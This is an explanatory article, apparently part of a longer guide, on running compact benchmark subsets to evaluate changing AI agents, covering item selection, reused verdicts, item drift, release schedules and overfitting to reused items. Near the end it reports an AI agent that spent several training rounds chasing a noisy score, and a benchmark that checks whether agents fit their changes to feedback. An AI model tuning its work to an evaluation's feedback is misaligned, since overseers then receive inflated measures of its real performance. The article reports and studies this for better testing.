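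The argument is strong for faults that persist. Ten tests of 500 items use as many items as one full run of 5,000. Suppose a fault that affects 20 of the 5,000 items appears at the third of ten checkpoints, and the developer runs 500 new random items at each checkpoint. The developer has an 88% chance of seeing the fault at the third checkpoint and a 99% chance of seeing it by the fourth. A single full run at the end would include all 20 affected items, but the developer would have made seven more changes by then and would have to work out which change caused the fault.

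The argument is much weaker for a fixed set, because running the same 500 items ten times adds no new prompts. It also fails for a fault introduced by the last change before release. The developer then has only one compact test to find the fault, and a random set of 500 items will miss it 12% of the time.

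## Running a compact set as a system changes

Most studies test a compact set once, on unrelated models, whereas a development team runs the same set for months on successive versions of one system. Over that time, the items may start to behave differently, and the developers learn which prompts their changes have to pass.

### A production agent over 52 days

She and Lin studied an analytics agent that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of monthly users. One run of its 519-question benchmark takes about three hours. They collected 574 runs over 52 days, while the agent's models, prompts and tools changed. They chose questions and fit item curves using the 287 runs from the first 28 days, then tested the methods on the 287 from the next 24. The table gives the mean absolute error in points.

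| Method | 100 questions | 200 questions | 300 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, plain average | 2.94 | 1.79 | 1.18 |
| Questions spread by difficulty, gp-IRT | 2.65 | 1.40 | 0.99 |
| Clusters of past results, gp-IRT | 2.46 | 2.12 | 1.27 |
| Clusters of IRT parameters, gp-IRT | 2.88 | 2.07 | 1.50 |
| Adaptive test, one ability | 2.92 | 1.37 | 0.79 |
| Adaptive test, several abilities | 1.97 | 1.03 | 0.58 |
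| Old verdicts reused for stable questions | 7.36 | 4.62 | 2.48 |

(The last method does not run a fixed number of questions, so its row shows the settings that ran nearly the same shares of the benchmark.)

To spread the questions by difficulty, She and Lin sorted them by Rasch difficulty, divided the list into equal strata, one for each question they wanted, and took the question closest to the middle of each. If every past run answered every question, sorting by past pass rate gives the same order, so a team can build such a set without IRT software. With 200 questions, this method was about as accurate as 260 random questions, and the adaptive test with several abilities was about as accurate as 330.

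Clustering past results worked well with 100 questions, but with 200 both kinds of cluster did worse than random selection. This may be because, as She and Lin suggest, runs of a single agent contain fewer distinct response patterns than the varied models in the tinyBenchmarks study, which makes the clusters less representative. Random sampling is also hard to beat when the sample is more than a third of the suite.

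### Why the team chose a fixed set

The team deployed a fixed set because it is simpler to run than an adaptive test and gives every version of the system the same questions. The team chose the difficulty-stratified sets, and users can pick 100, 200, 300 or 400 questions, depending on how much accuracy they need.

She and Lin then applied the sets, without refitting, to 299 runs of five other agent families with different frameworks, tools and models. With 200 questions, the error was 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for random questions. It had been 1.40 for the original agent. The stratified set beat random selection at 11 of the 12 sizes tested.

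The results for individual families were less consistent. In one family of 51 runs, 200 stratified questions estimated scores better than random ones (an error of 1.67 points against 1.97) but ranked the runs worse (a rank correlation of 0.51 against 0.62). With 150 questions, the stratified set ranked them better (0.69 against 0.54), so chance plays a large part in how well one fixed set ranks similar versions.

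The sets also needed few past runs. She and Lin rebuilt them ten times, using between one and 28 days of past runs. With 200 questions, the error ranged from 1.35 to 1.59 points, below the 1.79 for random questions. The single day had only 14 runs and gave an error of 1.41. Fourteen runs are enough to rank questions roughly by difficulty, but not to estimate detailed item curves. The agent was fairly mature and changed little from day to day, so a system under heavy redesign may need fresher data.

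### Reusing old verdicts

Another way to save runs is to skip questions that nearly always pass or nearly always fail. One setting skipped a question and reused its majority verdict if at least 83% of the past week's runs agreed on that verdict. This setting ran 38.7% of the benchmark and had an error of 4.62 points, more than twice that of a random sample of similar size.

The rule rounds each stable pass rate to 0 or 1. Suppose it skips 250 questions that the agent passes 90% of the time and 50 that it passes 10% of the time. The rule records 250 passes where the agent would have about 230, so the score is 3.9 points too high. Stricter rules reduce the error but skip few questions. When She and Lin skipped only questions on which all the past week's runs agreed, they still had to run 81.6% of the benchmark, and the error was 0.81 points. Running a random 77.1% of the benchmark gave a smaller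 error, 0.69 points, with fewer questions.

Most of this distortion is the same for every run, so it has little effect on the rankings. With 38.7% of the questions run, the rank correlation was 0.963, slightly better than the 0.957 for 200 random questions. But if an update makes the system start failing a skipped question, the recorded verdict stays the same, so the method is a poor choice for finding behavioural regressions.

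Old results can also enter a score by accident. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a study of AI agents that do machine-learning research, describes an evaluation script that returned saved results from earlier runs. Some training rounds looked better or worse than they were until the agent found the fault. Testing software should therefore store the model version, prompt and settings with every saved answer, and rerun the item if any of them has changed.

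### Score error and release decisions

She and Lin note that they measured score error and ranking, but not missed regressions, false alarms or agreement with release decisions based on the full benchmark. This limitation matters because a small average error can still produce many wrong decisions near a threshold.

Suppose a version needs a score of 70% for release, and the estimation errors are normally distributed around zero. A version whose full score would be 69% has a 33% chance of passing if the MAE is 1.79 points, 28% if it is 1.40 and 22% if it is 1.03. The best method in the study therefore prevents only about a third of the wrong passes that random questions would cause in this case.

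A team with saved full runs can measure how often a compact set would have changed its release decisions. For each pair of successive versions, the team applies its release rule to the full results and to the compact set's estimates, then counts the drops that the compact set missed and the false alarms it raised. The versions should be more recent than the runs used to choose the compact set's items.

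### The worst error for a coding agent

Ayyad and colleagues measured a subset's worst-case error. They used 58 runs of software-engineering agents, in three groups: 45 repeated runs of one agent, six runs of one agent with different models or settings, and seven runs covering five agent frameworks. They used earlier runs to choose the subset and later runs to test it, except among the repeated runs, which have no natural order.

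Their method groups tasks by how many past runs solved them and keeps the most typical tasks in each group. Before comparing the agent's steps, it removes words such as "passed" that reveal the outcome.

For each subset, they recorded the largest gap between its success rate and the full suite's on any later run. They call this the maximum error. A random method gives a different maximum error with each draw, so they drew 500 subsets and reported the median and the 95th percentile. The table shows the results in percentage points for subsets of 25 tasks from suites of 250.

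| Method | Model changes, median draw | Model changes, unlucky draw | Framework changes, median draw | Framework changes, unlucky draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tasks | 13.8 | 22.4 | 15.0 | 23.2 |
| Random tasks within groups by past passes | 9.6 | 15.9 | 9.6 | 14.9 |
| Most typical tasks within the same groups | 8.6 | 8.6 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

Most of the improvement on a median draw comes from grouping tasks by past passes, which requires only the old results. Analysing the agent's steps adds about a point and avoids the unlucky draws. With 30% of the tasks, this analysis reduced the median maximum error slightly for model changes and not at all for framework changes. Grouping by code repository barely helped at any subset size.

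The maximum error grows as more runs are included, so these figures are useful for comparing methods but do not limit the error on future versions. An error of 9 points is also far too large for choosing between similar versions. Among the six runs with different models, two runs had different outcomes on an average of 21% of the tasks. At that rate, detecting a 3-point difference with the usual power would take about 390 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks.

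Subsets of the same size can differ in cost. A full run used between 335 million and 945 million tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, and individual tasks differed in cost by a factor of up to 492. A random 10% of the tasks used 10% of the tokens on average, but the share was between 5.7% and 15% in most draws.

### Items that age

An item's difficulty can change from one generation of models to the next. If new models are simply more able, they pass more items, and the old item curves predict this. The curves are wrong when new models do better or worse on some items than their overall ability predicts. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* looks for the same effect between translations of a question.

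*CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested for such a change between models released before and after September 2024, when OpenAI's first reasoning model appeared. In data from the evaluator METR, progress seemed to move towards harder tasks. Success on tasks that take people 15 to 60 minutes rose by 6 percentage points a year before that date and by 37 after it, while success on tasks of under a minute stopped rising. But a Rasch model with fixed difficulties and steadily rising ability predicted almost the same later rates, 39 points a year for the 15-to-60-minute tasks and 2 for those under a minute. This is because success on easy tasks had reached its ceiling, and harder tasks had reached the steep part of the curve relating success to ability. Only tasks of over four hours improved clearly faster than predicted, at 21 points a year instead of 13.

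Agent results can't show whether the models caused this remaining gain, because developers usually run newer models with newer scaffolds. Meng and colleagues therefore turned to LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems that models answer directly. They had results for 66 models on 1,055 problems, which the contests had labelled easy, medium or hard. The test has three steps:

1. Estimate each model's ability θ from the easy and medium problems only, and hold it fixed.
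2. Fit the log-odds of solving hard problem i as αθ + cᵢ + δ × new, where cᵢ is a constant for the problem, α is the discrimination of hard problems, and "new" is 1 for models released after the cut-off and 0 for the others. A positive δ means that new models do better on hard problems than their ability predicts.
3. Set α by hand and repeat the fit with several values. If the fit estimates α and δ together, one can make up for the other and the answer is unstable.

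Assuming hard problems discriminate between models as well as the rest do (α = 1), Meng and colleagues estimated δ at 0.40, which raises a pass rate of 18% to about 25%. The 95% interval was 0.16 to 0.67 when they resampled problems and 0.09 to 0.60 when they resampled models. With α = 0.83, the value their data suggested, δ was 0.74, and it stayed positive up to about α = 1.22. The effect remained when they used only problems published after each model's release, so it is unlikely to come from models having seen the answers.

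The evidence is weaker for new model families. When Meng and colleagues resampled whole families, the interval included zero. Leaving out OpenAI's models cut the uncorrected estimate from 0.45 to 0.15. The evidence also comes only from competitive programming problems.

A shift of this size can still distort scores estimated from a compact set. About a third of the LiveCodeBench problems are hard. If a developer ran only the easy and medium ones and predicted the rest from old item curves, a typical new model's score would come out about 2.3 points too low. Most of this error cancels when both versions being compared belong to the new generation, but not when the developer replaces an older base model with a newer one. A random sample that includes hard problems in the right proportion avoids the error, because its plain average does not depend on item curves.

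*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) found more stability using 122 models and 1,000 MMLU-Pro items. Estimates of difficulty and discrimination changed relatively little when the researchers resampled the data or left out all of one developer's models. This suggests that a team need not refit after every new model. It does not contradict the shift on LiveCodeBench, because leaving out one developer is a different test from comparing generations.

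A compact set is usually too small to detect ageing. With 50 hard items, the pass rate of one new version has a standard error of about 5 points, so a shift from 18% to 25% could easily be due to chance. With all 350 hard problems, the standard error is about 2 points. The developer therefore needs full runs to check the item curves.

### A schedule of small and full runs

Some teams already test at several levels. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) describes three levels for an open-source coding agent. Tests with simulated model answers run on every code change and take seconds. Tests with a real model run daily and on request, cost $0.50 to $3 and take under five minutes. Full benchmarks run on demand, cost $100 to $1,000 and take hours. For agents with weekly releases, Ayyad and colleagues recommend running the full suite before each release and a subset for every change in between.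 The results of each full run then help the team choose the next subset.

For the 5,000-item suite in the running example, a developer who cares about 2-point differences could use this schedule:

| Occasion | Items to run | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Every change | 265 fixed items, plus the critical prompts | Find large drops and discard weak variants |
| Candidate for release | 1,685 new random items | Test whether a 2-point difference is real |
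| Release or material change | All 5,000 items | Measure the score, check each category and update the item data |

A week with 20 changes, three candidates and one release takes about 15,400 runs plus the critical prompts, compared with 120,000 if the developer ran the full suite all 24 times.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* shows why a release needs a broad test. In April 2026, the company added an instruction to its coding agent's system prompt to limit the length of messages. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regressions in the evaluations it ran. After users complained about quality, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for two models. It removed the instruction four days after release. The company now runs a broad suite for each model on every system prompt change, and gradually releases changes that might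 reduce intelligence. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) also advises running the full suite before deploying any prompt change.

Anthropic described another fault that even a full suite might have missed. The fault made the agent lose its earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a benchmark that runs every task without a pause cannot trigger it.

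Developers also need a rule for which changes require a full run. A new base model, scaffold, tool or scoring method clearly does. For smaller changes, the developer can count how many results on the compact set differ from the previous version's. If updates normally change 13% of results, about 34 of 265 items should differ. More than about 45 would be unusual and would justify running the full suite, even if the average score has not changed.

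### Logging the gap and deciding when to refit

Each full run can also be used to test the compact set without running more prompts. The developer takes the results on the compact items from the full run, calculates the estimate as usual and records its gap from the full score. Both figures should come from the same run, because running the compact items separately would add random variation in the model's answers. The log should also include the gap for each category score and for the change in score since the previous version.

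A constant gap is easy to handle. If the estimate is always about 1 point too high, the developer can subtract 1 point. A gap that changes suggests that the items or the system have changed. *AgentAssay* (2026), a paper on testing agents, mentions a tool that looks for drift with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method from industrial quality control. If eₜ is the gap at full run t minus its usual average, the developer calculates

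Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − k),

and investigates when S exceeds a limit h. Common choices are half a standard deviation for k and four standard deviations for h. Suppose the gap normally has a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so that k = 0.9 and h = 7.2. Four successive deviations of 2.5, 1.9, 3.3 and 3.2 points bring S to 1.6, 2.6, 5.0 and 7.3. None of the four is unusual alone, but together they cross the limit. A second sum, with the signs reversed, detects estimates that become too low. With both sums and independent, normally distributed gaps, a false alarm occurs about once in 170 full runs.

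She and Lin recommend recalibrating after material changes and after sustained shifts in results on individual questions. Ayyad and colleagues recommend having at least three past runs, but using only the two or three most recent if full runs are infrequent. A new model that scores above all the source models is another reason to refit, because predictions often fail outside the range of past scores.

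Refitting takes little computing time once the full results exist. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) fits each period's results once and combines them with the estimates from earlier periods, so the computation grows only with the new data. Keeping each period's estimates separate also lets a developer see which items have shifted before merging the estimates.

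Refitting does not help if the suite has run out of suitable items. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) keeps the items that at least one reference model passes between 20% and 80% of the time. The paper predicts that this set will contain too few useful items for some future models. In that case, its method generates new items and places them on the existing difficulty scale.

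When the developer replaces the compact set, the latest full run contains results for both the old and the new items. Calculating an estimate from each set's results in that run shows how much of any jump in the score comes from changing the set.

### Tuning to the reused items

A team that tests every change on the same items will tend to keep changes that suit those items. This can happen by chance alone. Suppose a developer tries 20 changes, none of which has any real effect, and compares each with the old version on the same 100 items. Each difference has a standard error of 3.6 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 because every comparison uses the old version's answers, the highest-scoring change will appear, on average, almost 5 points better than the old version.

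The agent in *Beyond Final Scores* made this mistake. One training round scored 52% on 50 samples, and the agent spent the next six rounds trying to match or beat that result. A score from 50 samples has a standard error of 7 points, and the scores had been varying by about 6 points. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each scored 66.7% on 24 development items, but their scores differed by 8.3 points on 120 new items.

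Giving an optimiser the individual answers makes tuning faster, but the gains on those items can be larger than the gains on new ones. In the prompt experiments by Mitra and Mahmud, GPT-5 received the results on the validation items, and the program kept the prompt that scored best on them. Across 17 rewritten prompts, the average gain was 7.9 points on those items and 5.2 on separate test items. On the hearsay test, one model gained 12 points on the 25 validation items but lost 2 on the test items, while the other gained 20 and 2. In a separate experiment, the researchers deliberately used the test items as feedback, and accuracy on them was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% without that feedback.

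Developers can also overfit an automatic judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a team that adjusted a judge's prompt until the judge agreed with human labels on 80% of 15 code directories. On the full set of 54 repositories, it agreed on 51.9%. If the 15 were among the 54, the judge agreed with people on only about 41% of the other 39. A compact set scored by such a judge could show an improvement that human raters would not find.

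The usual protection is a second set that is not used in development. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), a test of whether agents can improve language models, gives the agent full results from one suite after each round. It uses a second suite, with different items that test the same abilities, only after the final round. A gain that appears only on the first suite shows that the agent has fitted its changes to the feedback.

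A developer with one suite can keep the 265 fixed items for daily work and draw the candidate test from the rest. At each full run, the developer should compare how much the system has improved since the last full run on the fixed items and on the other 4,735. When the two versions disagree on 13% of items, chance alone rarely makes these improvements differ by more than about 4.5 points. A larger gap in favor of the fixed items suggests that the system has been tuned to them, as do smaller gaps in the same direction over several releases.

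Developers still have to read failed items to understand what an update broke. Once they have used an item from the candidate test to fix the system, they should move it to the development set and draw another in its place. This gradually uses up the suite's unseen items, so developers have to keep writing new ones, and they should run the old version of the system on these before including them in a comparison.
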